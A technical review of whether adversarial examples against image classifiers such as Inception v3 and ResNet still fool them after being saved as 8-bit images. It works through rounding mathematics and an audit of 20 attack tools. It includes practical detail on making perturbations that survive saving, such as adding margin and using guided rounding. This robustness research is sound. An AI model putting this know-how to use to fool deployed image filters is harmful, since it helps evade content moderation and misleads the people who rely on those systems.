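# Do adversarial perturbations survive conversion to 8-bit images?

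## How digital images are stored and what an adversarial attack computes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, or one the attacker has chosen. In the standard case, the input is a photograph that a classifier (a model that assigns a label to each picture) recognises correctly. The attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a different label.

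Most attack programs treat each colour value in an image as a real number that can change by any fraction. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Saving the altered image therefore rounds the values that the attack computed, and the saved image may no longer fool the model.

### From the file to the model

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. With eight bits, each number can take 2⁸ = 256 values. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception v3, holds 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. One step on the scale is called a grey level, even in a colour channel, and the pixel grid is the set of all images whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Eight bits is the usual depth, but PNG, a lossless image format, allows from 1 to 16 bits per value, according to W3C's *Candidate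 Recommendation Snapshot* (2025) for the format's third edition.

When software loads a colour value of 128 from an image file, it reads a whole number. Dividing by 255 puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.50196. Many systems then shift and stretch the scale again to suit the particular network. This step is known as normalisation, and it has no standard formula. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three formulas that were in use for classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a stored value i, Inception v3 in the software library Keras uses 2i/255 − 1. An attack tool named ZOO uses i/255 − 0.5 for the same network. The VGG and ResNet networks in Keras subtract the mean of the training images from i, without dividing. The first formula converts 128 and its two neighbours as follows.

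| Value in the file | Divided by 255 | Input to Inception v3 in Keras |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 0.49804 | −0.00392 |
| 128 | 0.50196 | 0.00392 |
| 129 | 0.50588 | 0.01176 |

The network receives these inputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which have much finer steps. About 65,800 float32 numbers lie between 128/255 and 129/255, and dividing an 8-bit pixel value by 255 produces none of them. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, stress that rescaling maps each whole number to exactly one floating-point number, so the input remains discrete however many decimals it has. Resizing does produce values in between, because it blends neighbouring pixels, but it happens inside the classifier, after the attacker has submitted the image.

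### What limits an attack, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. A budget, written ε, caps the change to any single colour value, so with ε = 8, a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. In Google Brain's contest between attacks and defences at the 2017 NIPS conference, the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels at random for each batch of 100 images (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*).

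Distortion measures the size of the whole perturbation, usually as the root mean square change in grey levels. Changing every value by 8 gives a distortion of 8. Changing one value in a hundred by 8 uses the same budget but gives a distortion of 0.8.

A classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is how far the scores are past the point where the output changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label, such as "airplane", and the margin is the airplane score minus the highest other score. The images where this margin is zero form the decision boundary. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

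Most attacks use a gradient to find a perturbation. The gradient lists, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the model's loss, a measure of its error, rises as that value rises. Computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, from black-box attackers, who typically can only submit inputs and observe labels or confidence scores. Researchers make the strong assumption of white-box access mainly to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting perturbation also fools the target model.

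A true black-box attacker does not know which normalisation formula the system applies. Bu and colleagues therefore reclassify several supposedly black-box tools, including ZOO, as grey-box, because these tools call the target system's own normaliser.

### Three attacks, in grey levels

In the rules below, x is the original image, z is the image the attack is building, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss at z. All values are on a scale from 0 to 255, and "clip" changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

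The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

z = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x)))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so with ε = 4 a value of 128 becomes 132 or 124. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such a crude step works. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε · m · n. The change to each input stays small while the total grows with n, which is 268,203 for an Inception-sized picture. Their well-known demonstration on GoogLeNet used a step of .007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to one grey level. In general, FGSM's output lies on the pixel grid exactly when ε is a whole number of grey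 levels.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the step with a smaller size and recomputed the gradient each time. They assumed whole-number pixel values and moved each value by one grey level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of ε = 8. As a result, every intermediate image is a valid 8-bit image when the budget is a whole number.

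Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random start:

start: z = x + random numbers between −ε and ε

repeat: z ← Π(z + α · sign(∇L(z)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took seven steps of 2 grey levels each, with ε set to 8 grey levels. Their hardest test used 20 steps.

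Those settings are whole numbers, but the random start adds a fractional amount to each value. Suppose a value of 128 starts at 131.37. Two steps of 2 raise it to 135.37. A third would raise it to 137.37, but the projection cuts it back to 136, the whole number at the top of its allowed range. If the value never reached the edge of that range, it would still end in .37 when the attack finished. Other versions of PGD limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation and scale each step by the gradient's length, so nearly every value they produce is fractional.

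FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks: they do as much damage as they can within ε. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced (C&W) is a minimum-distortion attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Its Euclidean version minimises

‖z − x‖² + c · f(z), where f(z) = max(best other score − target score, −κ)

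The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second penalises the image until the target label leads by a margin of κ, after which it stops falling. To keep every value in range, the attack sets z = 127.5 · (tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 255, and adjusts the unconstrained variable w:

repeat: w ← w − a gradient step on the expression above

The Adam optimiser sets the size of each step. An outer search looks for the smallest constant c at which the attack still succeeds, since a larger c causes more distortion than necessary.

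Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main attacks. With that setting, the objective doesn't favour any change beyond what flips the label, so the resulting image lies just past the decision boundary. For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, they report a mean Euclidean distance of 0.32, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 and dividing by the square root of 268,203, the number of values in each image, gives a root-mean-square distortion of about 0.16 grey levels. The smallest change an 8-bit file can record in any value is one grey level.

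### The problem stated formally

Let F(z) be the label the model returns when it receives the image z directly, where F includes normalisation, and let R be rounding to the nearest point on the pixel grid. Given an original image x, the attack produces a real-valued adversarial example z with F(z) ≠ F(x). Saving z rounds it to s = R(z). An untargeted attack fails after saving if F(s) = F(x), and a targeted attack fails if F(s) is not the chosen label.

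Bonnet and colleagues split the change into parts:

u = z − x, q = s − z, e = s − x = u + q

The attack uses the gradient to choose the perturbation u. Saving the image then adds a rounding error q, whose entries lie between −½ and ½. Plain rounding determines q without using the model. The model that reads the file responds to the sum, e = u + q.

Bu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at software. A working image classifier consists of a normaliser followed by a neural network, and most attacks target only the network. A whole-number image can be converted to network inputs and back unchanged, but arbitrary network inputs generally change when converted to a file and back, because the file can't store fractions. They call this the discretization problem, a term from Carlini and Wagner, who described it in 2016. Carlini and Wagner solved for real numbers and then rounded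 them. They expected rounding to degrade the result only slightly, but they counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still worked. They also noted that earlier researchers could ignore rounding because it rarely affects an FGSM attack that changes every pixel by 10% of the range, whereas it could affect their own much smaller perturbations.

Many later researchers left out this check. Bu and colleagues analysed 35 methods and found that 34 search among real numbers. In their experiments on 20 public tools, the share of successful attacks lost in conversion ranged from none to all. They also found GitHub users asking why their adversarial examples stopped working after saving, unsure whether the fault lay in the attack code or in how they had saved the image.

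### Can an attacker supply floating-point values?

8-bit storage doesn't constrain an attacker who never has to save a file. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues define a digital attack as one in which the adversary can choose the exact float32 values that enter the model. In a physical attack, their other category, the input reaches the model through a camera or microphone. Their real-world example of a digital attack is someone who uploads a PNG file designed to make a web service read it incorrectly, for instance to get spam past a filter. Under their definition, a real-valued adversarial example is a complete attack without being converted to 8 bits.

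Bonnet and colleagues call it a "misconception in the threat analysis" to assume that a white-box attacker can give the target classifier arbitrary numbers. An attacker who knows the network's internals can build a private copy that accepts any numbers, but the target is the deployed classifier. Someone who has the source code of a social network's image tagger must still publish a picture in a format that the platform can read. Bonnet and colleagues regard the malformed PNG as an attack on the image loader, which is a matter for ordinary software security, like a buffer overflow. They add that an attacker able to inject any floating-point value would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1, yet the literature keeps that limit. This last argument is the weakest of the three, since a system could accept floating-point arrays and still reject values outside the range.

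The dispute is more about the definition than the contest. Entrants had to save their adversarial images as PNG files, so the scores already reflect the effect of saving. Kurakin and colleagues also acknowledge that rounding to 8 bits is sometimes enough to defeat L-BFGS, an early minimum-distortion attack. The looser assumption was nonetheless widespread. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial examples from computer-vision conferences in 2019 and judged that 88% proposed attacks whose outputs were not images. Only three papers clearly worked with whole-number pixels, and two of those concerned attacks in the physical world.

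NIST still classes images as a continuous domain, unlike text, and says that gradient methods therefore apply to them directly. In its discussion of cybersecurity, it also warns that attacks from continuous domains produce infeasible examples when the data must obey constraints, as network traffic and program files must. A real-valued image that an 8-bit file cannot store is infeasible in much the same sense.

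Direct access is a reasonable assumption for studying the network alone. A developer who trains a model on adversarial examples, for instance, feeds it arrays directly, so no file is needed. The assumption is also cautious for a defender, because every 8-bit image within a budget is also a real-valued image within that budget. If no real-valued image within the budget can fool the model, no 8-bit image within it can either. But a successful real-valued attack does not establish that any 8-bit file will fool the model. Some attackers may have something close to direct access, for example where a service accepts numerical arrays, or where the loader keeps all 16 bits of a 16-bit PNG, which has 257 steps for every 8-bit grey level.

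An attacker can only submit an image file to an upload filter, a photo tagger or any other service that takes pictures from the public. For claims about attacks on such services, the relevant figure is therefore the post-save success rate, the share of images that still fool the model after being saved to a file and read back. Saving as a lossless PNG is a milder test than saving as a JPEG, because JPEG compression alters the pixel values further.

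## What rounding to whole pixel values does to a small perturbation

The original image's pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the altered image is the same as rounding the perturbation: R(x + u) = x + R(u). If an attack raises a colour value from 128 to 128.3, saving returns it to 128, which removes the whole change. If the attack raises it to 131.3, saving gives 131, which removes the same 0.3 but only about a tenth of the change.

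In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) calculated how rounding affects the distortion of a whole image. Bonnet and colleagues repeated the calculation in grey levels and added the case of the sign attack, FGSM. Both groups model the perturbation as a vector of length ρ in a random direction and ignore clipping at 0 and 255. For an image with n colour values, the root-mean-square distortion is σ = ρ/√n. Its square, σ², is the average squared change per value, called the power of the perturbation.

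### Changes of several grey levels

When an attack changes most values by several grey levels, the results are about equally likely to land anywhere between two whole numbers. The rounding error q is then spread evenly between −½ and ½, and it has no correlation with the change u that the attack made. Its mean is zero and its mean square is

∫ q² dq, from −½ to ½, = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The squared change in a saved value is (u + q)² = u² + 2uq + q². The middle term averages zero, so over the whole image

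expected squared distortion = ρ² + n/12

Rounding makes the perturbation slightly larger, but the increase hardly matters when the perturbation is already large. Signal-processing engineers call this the high-resolution regime. A distortion of 4 grey levels becomes √(16 + 1/12), or 4.01. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, where attacks need large changes. Converted to grey levels, the mean distortion of the C&W attack was 17.6 without rounding and 17.7 with it. Rounding also has little effect on the FGSM attack that Carlini and Wagner used as their example of harmless rounding, since it can alter that attack's changes of 25.5 grey levels by at most 2%.

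The formula can't hold for very small perturbations. If u is zero everywhere, the image is already on the pixel grid and rounding changes nothing, but the formula predicts a distortion of √(1/12), or 0.29 grey levels. Bonnet and colleagues give the condition for the high-resolution regime as ρ much greater than 1, which is too loose. An Inception-sized image has 268,203 values, so √n is about 518, and a distortion of only 0.2 grey levels has a length of about 104. The condition should instead compare σ, the size of the typical change, with one grey level.

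### Changes below half a grey level

A value moves only if the attack changes it by more than half a grey level. To find how many values do, one needs the distribution of the individual changes. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, each component of a randomly directed vector follows an almost exactly normal (Gaussian) distribution, here with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Half a grey level is 1/(2σ) standard deviations from the mean, and changes can exceed it in either direction, so

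share of values that move = 2(1 − Φ(1/(2σ)))

As long as changes beyond 1.5 grey levels are rare, every value that moves is exactly one grey level from the original and adds 1 to the squared distortion. The same expression therefore gives the power after rounding.

If a Gaussian perturbation has σ = 0.2 grey levels, half a grey level is 2.5 standard deviations, so the probability that a value rounds to a different level is 2(1 − Φ(2.5)) = 0.0124. About 1.2% of the values change, or roughly 3,300 in an Inception-sized image, and the rest round back to their original values. The perturbation's power falls from 0.04 to 0.0124, a loss of 69%.

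For larger σ, some values move by two levels or more. Since ℓ² is the sum of the first ℓ odd numbers, each further level that a change reaches adds the next odd number:

power after rounding = Σ (2ℓ − 1) · 2(1 − Φ((2ℓ − 1)/(2σ))), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …

The table compares this sum with the high-resolution formula.

| Distortion before rounding (σ) | Share of values that move | Power before | Power after | High-resolution formula |
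|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.010 | 0.0000006 | 0.093 |
| 0.16 | 0.18% | 0.026 | 0.0018 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.123 |
| 0.283 | 7.7% | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.000 | 1.083 | 1.083 |

At σ = 0.1, the expected number of pixel values that change in an Inception-sized image is 0.15, so the saved image is usually identical to the original. At σ = 0.5, the high-resolution formula is within 3% of the correct figure. Rounding shrinks the perturbation below a crossover point between these two values of σ and enlarges it above that point. Bonnet and colleagues put the crossover at a power of 0.08 for 299 by 299 ImageNet images, a distortion of 0.283 grey levels. Solving for the point where the power is the same before and after rounding gives 0.083. The number of pixels hardly affects this result, because once n is large,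 it appears only through σ.

Bonnet and colleagues define c = (2ℓ − 1)/(2ρ) and give the large-n probability that a rounded change reaches level ℓ as 2Φ(√n · c/2). Zhang and colleagues print the same expression. This can't be right, because it gives a probability of 1.79 for σ = 0.2 and ℓ = 1. The correct formula, derived here, is 2(1 − Φ(√n · c)). The error appears to be a misprint that doesn't affect their conclusions. Both papers also give an exact formula, based on the incomplete beta function, that agrees with the corrected one, and the reported crossover is where the corrected formula places it.

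### Evenly and unevenly spread changes

FGSM changes every value by the same amount, ε, except those that clip, so rounding has the same effect on all the unclipped values. In general, the distortion after rounding is ε rounded to the nearest whole grey level. If ε is below 0.5, the saved image is identical to the original. If ε is between 0.5 and 1, every change grows to a full grey level, so an attack with ε = 0.6 has a distortion of 1 after saving, which exceeds its budget. Rounding can also shrink the distortion, for example from 1.4 to 1.

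Bonnet and colleagues ran this test against ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier, with ε between 0 and 1. Plain rounding removed the perturbation entirely when ε was below the threshold. For any ε above it, the saved image was the same as with ε = 1, and nearly all of those images fooled the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues point out that some attack code truncates instead of rounding. Truncation drops the fraction, so 128.3 becomes 128 and 127.7 becomes 127. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 grey levels, truncation removes every increase and enlarges every decrease to a full grey level. The half-grey-level threshold applies only to software that rounds to the nearest whole number.

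Most attacks produce neither identical changes nor normally distributed ones, and rounding can affect two perturbations with equal distortion very differently. Rounding removes more than two thirds of the power of a normally distributed perturbation with σ = 0.2. A perturbation that changes 1% of the values by exactly 2 grey levels also has a distortion of 0.2, but rounding doesn't alter it.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how well attacks that limit the sum of all absolute changes still work when the change to any single value is also capped. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and data set, caps of 32 grey levels or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled. For the small CIFAR pictures, which have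 3,072 colour values, the total allowance was equivalent to 1,020 grey levels. Rounding would erase this change if it were spread evenly, at 0.33 grey levels per value, but would leave it intact if it were concentrated in changes of 16 grey levels to about 64 values. The caps they selected ranged from 2 to 32 grey levels, so none of them forces an attack to use changes small enough for rounding to erase.

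The normal model is therefore a guide to typical behaviour, and results for a particular image may differ. If the gradient is concentrated in a small part of the image, an attack whose changes follow the gradient will probably do somewhat better than the model implies, because its largest changes are further above the average.

### How large the perturbations are

Most attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers produce perturbations below the crossover. The untargeted C&W attack, for example, has a mean distortion of about 0.16 grey levels. If those changes were normally distributed, saving the image would leave only about 480 of the 268,203 values changed and remove 93% of the perturbation's power. Zhang and colleagues report even smaller perturbations for the two best attacks in their comparison, using 100 gradient computations per image. Without rounding, the mean distortions were equivalent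 to about 0.08 grey levels for their own Boundary Projection attack and 0.14 for DDN.

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) tested their minimum-distortion attack, FMN, on two ImageNet classifiers. The largest allowed change was 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.1 grey levels. FMN reached a success rate of 55.2% on ResNet18 and 49.0% on VGG, while PGD reached 51.0% and 49.0%. Every change is well below half a grey level, so plain rounding restores all the attacked images to their originals, however the changes are distributed.

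Models trained on adversarial examples require larger perturbations. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) measured the distortion needed to halve a classifier's accuracy in white-box attacks. It was between 0.08 and 0.19 grey levels for 14 of the 16 models, all pre-2021 ImageNet classifiers, and 2.56 for an adversarially trained ResNet50. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as distortion grew, which allows an estimate of how many correctly classified images would be misclassified at the crossover of 0.283. The estimate is about 86% for an ordinary ResNet50, whose accuracy halves at 0.10, and 7% for the adversarially trained version.

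Maho and colleagues took these measurements on 8-bit images, after gradient-guided rounding. A distortion of 0.10 can mean that only 1% of the pixel values change, by one grey level each. Very slight adversarial perturbations therefore do exist among 8-bit images, though ordinary rounding is a poor way to find them. In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, a follow-up on guided rounding, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) concluded that requiring whole pixel values does not increase the distortion.

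### From distortion to the model's answer

A perturbation can keep its size and still stop working, so distortion alone doesn't determine whether the saved image fools the model. Let L(z) be the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the correct label. L is negative for the original image and positive when an untargeted attack succeeds, and its positive value is the margin. Let g be the gradient of L at z. If the model is close to linear over the distance that rounding covers, then

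L(s) ≈ L(z) + g·q

where g·q multiplies each entry of the gradient by the rounding error in the same position and adds up the products. The attack survives saving if the sum on the right stays above zero.

In the high-resolution regime, each rounding error is as likely to help the attack as to hurt it, so most of the n products cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ‖g‖/√12, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The attack's own changes add up instead, because their signs match the gradient's. A perturbation that points along g with a distortion of σ raises L by σ√n · ‖g‖. For an Inception-sized image and σ = 1, that is about 1,800 times the standard deviation of the rounding term, even though the rounding error in a single value can be half as large as the attack's change to it. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same accumulation over many inputs to explain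 why FGSM works.

When every change is smaller than half a grey level, rounding removes the whole perturbation. The rounding errors are then the perturbation with its sign reversed (q = −u), so they don't cancel one another as unrelated errors would. The rounding term becomes −g·u, which exactly offsets the attack's gain. The saved image is identical to the original, so the model returns its original answer.

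Between these extremes, rounding keeps the largest changes and deletes the rest. Suppose again that the changes are normally distributed and proportional to the gradient, and let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution. The share of the attack's gain that remains after saving is then

(2/σ) · Σ φ((2ℓ − 1)/(2σ)), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …

The share of the attack's effect that survives rounding is 4% at σ = 0.16, 18% at σ = 0.2, 59% at σ = 0.283 and 99% at σ = 0.5. At the crossover, σ = 0.283, distortion hardly changes, but the attack loses about two fifths of its effect. Rounding there replaces many small, useful changes with fewer, larger ones, which add more to the squared distortion than to L. Comparing distortion before and after saving therefore understates how much the attack is weakened.

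For an FGSM attack with ε between 0.5 and 1, the rounding error has the same sign as the attack's change in every position. Under the linear approximation, g·q is then positive, so saving the image makes the attack stronger but also increases the distortion.

### Why stopping at the boundary leaves no margin

A minimum-distortion attack is designed to end where L is barely above zero. Pintor and colleagues describe one such attack, FMN, which estimates the remaining distance to the boundary by dividing the correct label's lead by the size of the gradient while the image is still classified correctly. Once the image crosses the boundary, FMN reduces its budget until the image crosses back, then raises the budget by a smaller amount, and keeps alternating in ever smaller steps.

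When L(z) is close to zero, the sign of g·q determines whether the attack survives rounding. If the rounding error is independent of the attack, about half of the saved images should stop being adversarial, however large the perturbation is. If rounding erases part of the perturbation, nearly all of them should. In that case, at σ = 0.2, L would fall 82% of the way back to its value for the original image.

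Bonnet and colleagues attacked four pictures with the Euclidean version of PGD and kept the smallest perturbation that worked on each. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the rounded images had distortions of 0.23 to 0.33 grey levels, and all four regained their correct labels. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the distortions were between 7 and 12 grey levels, a size at which rounding adds less than 0.2% to the perturbation's power, yet three of the four pictures still regained their correct labels. Four hand-picked pictures can't establish a rate, but they show that an attack can fail after rounding even when its perturbation is many grey levels in size.

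As this example indicates, you can't tell from an attack's name whether it leaves a margin. PGD becomes a minimum-distortion attack if a researcher searches for the smallest budget that works. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, applies such a search to every fixed-budget attack it includes. With this search, APGD, an automated version of PGD, finds perturbations about as small as those from attacks designed to minimize distortion. Conversely, C&W leaves a margin if the user sets κ above zero.

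How much larger a perturbation must be to survive rounding depends on the regime. If rounding errors are independent, a margin of two standard deviations would keep about 98% of images adversarial. When the gradient's entries are all of similar size, an attack on an Inception-sized image can gain that margin by adding about 0.001 grey levels to each change. In the small-change regime, the increase must be far larger. Suppose a real-valued attack needs a distortion of 0.1 to reach the boundary. Under the normal model, its perturbation must be about 2.5 times as large (σ = 0.245) for enough of it to survive rounding. The saved image then has a distortion of 0.20, twice what the real-valued attack needed.

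### Where the linear approximation fails

When rounding erases the perturbation completely, the saved file and the original are the same image, so this result requires no approximation. The other results assume that g stays constant between z and s. Bonnet and colleagues compared the linear estimate with the true loss as they rounded more and more values in the harmful direction. The estimate was often poor for ResNet-18 and the ordinary ResNet-50 and much better for the adversarially trained network. They suspect that the adversarially trained network's small gradient explains the difference.

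Part of the discrepancy may come from their choice of loss, a difference between two probabilities, which must stay between −1 and 1, whereas a linear estimate has no limit. A difference between raw scores, like L above, isn't bounded this way, but it can still curve. The next term in the expansion is ½ qᵀHq, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. For independent rounding errors, this term averages to the sum of H's diagonal entries divided by 24. Positive and negative errors contribute equally to it, so it doesn't cancel as g·q does, and on a strongly curved model it could outweigh the linear term. Its sign depends on the model, so curvature might either help an attack survive rounding or make it fail.

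The approximation is thus least reliable for undefended networks, which are also where rounding matters most because successful perturbations are so small. So Bonnet and colleagues ran the classifier on the rounded candidates to check which ones worked, instead of relying on the linear estimate.

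## How much attack success is lost when the image is saved

The calculations in the previous section predict that saving the image will leave some attacks untouched and undo most of the successes of others. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 confirm this. In the largest set of experiments, one attack fooled the classifier on all 100 test images both before and after conversion to whole numbers. Another fooled it on all 100 before conversion but only 10 after.

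### What researchers assumed

The earliest work on adversarial examples took 8-bit storage into account. Goodfellow and colleagues matched the FGSM step to the smallest bit of an image, as Bu and colleagues point out, so conversion introduces almost no error. Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to "slightly degrade" their results. When it did more than that, they repaired the rounded image with a further search, and they measured their published success rates after rounding. In one case they fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, so a change of one grey level per pixel can be enough if the attacker chooses the changes well.

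Later researchers mostly kept the assumption but stopped checking it. Bonnet and colleagues surveyed 25 papers from 2019 and found that 88% proposed attacks that don't output images. Only one purely digital attack, DDN, clearly used whole-number pixels. DDN is a minimum-distortion attack that can round the image at every step, and Bonnet and colleagues were surprised that the DDN paper compared it with attacks that had no such constraint. They also note that the adversarial pictures printed in the surveyed papers must have been rounded for publication, so nobody can be sure that the printed versions fool a classifier.

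The survey is about how the papers define a pixel. Some authors may have rounded their images in code without mentioning it, and an attack may survive rounding even if its paper ignores it. Measuring how much success the attacks lose when the image is saved requires running them.

### The audit of 20 attack tools

Bu and colleagues began by reading the papers and source code of 35 methods. Of these, 25 search for adversarial examples and 10 are verification methods, which try to prove that none exist. Only BIM, the attack by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio that moves each value by one grey level per step, searches among whole-number images. Five of the other 34 methods make some allowance for conversion and 29 make none. For 23 of those 29, no user setting would keep the values whole. In the 2022 journal version, Bu and colleagues count a second whole-number method in one paragraph, which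 reduces the 29 to 28, but keep 29 in the abstract.

Bu and colleagues then ran 20 tools, using the original developers' code and default settings. Eight ran on MNIST, and six of those were verification tools. The other 12 attacked ImageNet classifiers. For these, they drew 100 classes at random and took one image from each, using only images that four standard networks all classified correctly. They used targeted attacks wherever the tool allowed it.

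With N test images, suppose the attack produces V real-valued adversarial examples, and W images are still adversarial after conversion to whole numbers. Bu and colleagues define three measures:

success rate = V / N

true success rate = W / N

gap = (success rate − true success rate) / success rate

The gap is a share of the original successes, so it can be much larger than the drop in percentage points. For example, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 58 images before conversion and 6 after, a drop of 52 points but a gap of 52/58, or 90%. The true success rate is close to the success rate after saving, but Bu and colleagues converted the images with each tool's own routine rather than saving them all in the same file format.

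The table gives the results for the 12 ImageNet attacks. The last column shows the mean squared errors from Bu and colleagues' appendix, converted to grey levels on the assumption that they were computed on a pixel scale of width 1.

| Attack | Network | Success before | Success after | Gap | Distortion (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
| MBIM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
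| JSMA | VGG19 | 96% | 96% | 0% | – |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% | 9% | 10.2 |
| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% | 23% | 1.2 |
| NES-PGD | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% | 47% | 7.6 |
| DeepXplore | ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 | 65% | 28% | 57% | 37 |
| DBA | VGG19 | 100% | 28% | 72% | 1.1 |
| DeepFool | ResNet34 | 100% | 23% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% | 88% | 11.6 |
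| ZOO | Inception v3 | 58% | 6% | 90% | 0.8 |
| C&W (Euclidean) | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0.3 |

Seven of these attacks are white-box. MBIM adds momentum to BIM, and JSMA alters a few pixels at a time, setting each to an extreme value. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. DeepXplore looks for images on which several networks disagree. The other five attacks are black-box. ZOO, NES-PGD and Bandits estimate the gradient from queries, while GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm to alter images over successive generations. DBA uses only the label the model returns. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it gradually towards the original.

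Of the 20 tools, 14 lost some of their successes and eight lost more than half. The smallest loss was for FGSM on MNIST, where the success rate fell from 98.61% to 98.58%, or by three images in 10,000. The default budget was 0.3 of the range, which is 76.5 grey levels, so every unclipped change included half a level that had to be rounded when the image was saved. With a budget of 76 grey levels, saving the images did not change the success rate.

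C&W's 10% result doesn't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's report of complete success after rounding. Bu and colleagues got the 10% result on ImageNet with the default tool, which doesn't include the repair search, and they had to get a version with that search from Carlini. Anyone else who saved the default tool's output would have had the same weakened attack.

### Step size and margin

BIM loses no attack success because its images already have valid 8-bit pixel values. Rounding doesn't change them, so even images just past the decision boundary stay adversarial. The same is true of JSMA, and of MBIM with suitable steps. Zero loss for these attacks therefore doesn't show how robust the images would be to a different kind of change.

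Whether an attack that produces fractional values survives rounding depends on how much of its effect rounding removes and how much it can lose and still succeed. C&W's distortion in the audit was 0.31 grey levels, and under the normal model in the previous section, rounding at that size removes about 29% of the attack's effect. With κ at 0, the image has almost no margin to absorb that loss. When Bu and colleagues raised κ, 99 of the 100 images survived rounding, but the distortion roughly doubled.

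Even an attack with a large perturbation can fail after rounding if its margin is close to zero. The clearest case is C&W on MNIST, where the distortion in the same appendix works out at about 17 grey levels. Rounding moves each value by at most half a grey level, so it barely changes the size of such a perturbation, but without the repair search the success rate fell from 100% to 22.9%. "Slightly degrade" therefore describes the change in distortion for these images but understates the loss of attack success. Bu and colleagues also ran C&W with a coarser search for the constant c, using three steps instead of nine and a different starting value. The distortion was almost the same, but 60% of the images survived rounding. A less exact search probably leaves more images some way past the boundary.

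If the margin is near zero and the rounding errors are unrelated to the attack, about half the images should survive. NES-PGD fits this prediction (53 of 100 images survived), and DeepXplore comes close (28 of 65). Only 28 DBA images survived when the attack ran for its default 5,000 iterations, but 51 survived when it was stopped after 1,000, while the perturbation was still about 5 grey levels in size.

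More than half of the adversarial images from GenAttack and L-BFGS survive being saved, plausibly because both attacks can leave images further inside the target class. GenAttack makes large random changes, which can carry an image well past the decision boundary before the attack stops. With a smaller budget and fixed mutation settings, its survivors fell from 91 to 46. L-BFGS minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target label's probability rises, whereas the C&W loss stops falling once the target label leads by κ.

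DeepFool has the same listed distortion as L-BFGS, but only 23 of its images still fool the network after saving. It enlarges its final perturbation by only 2% to cross the decision boundary, which leaves very little margin. The comparison is weak evidence because the appendix lists the same mean squared error, to three digits, for both attacks even though they ran against different networks, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

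The Bandits result is harder to explain. Only 11 of its 94 successes survived, even though its perturbations average almost 12 grey levels and rounding can erase very little of them. Even if the images lay exactly on the decision boundary, rounding would undo only about half of the successes, so something else must have pushed the images back towards their original labels. The boundary may curve around the region of wrong answers, so that a small random change is more likely to move an image out of the region than to leave it inside. The conversion may also have introduced a systematic error.

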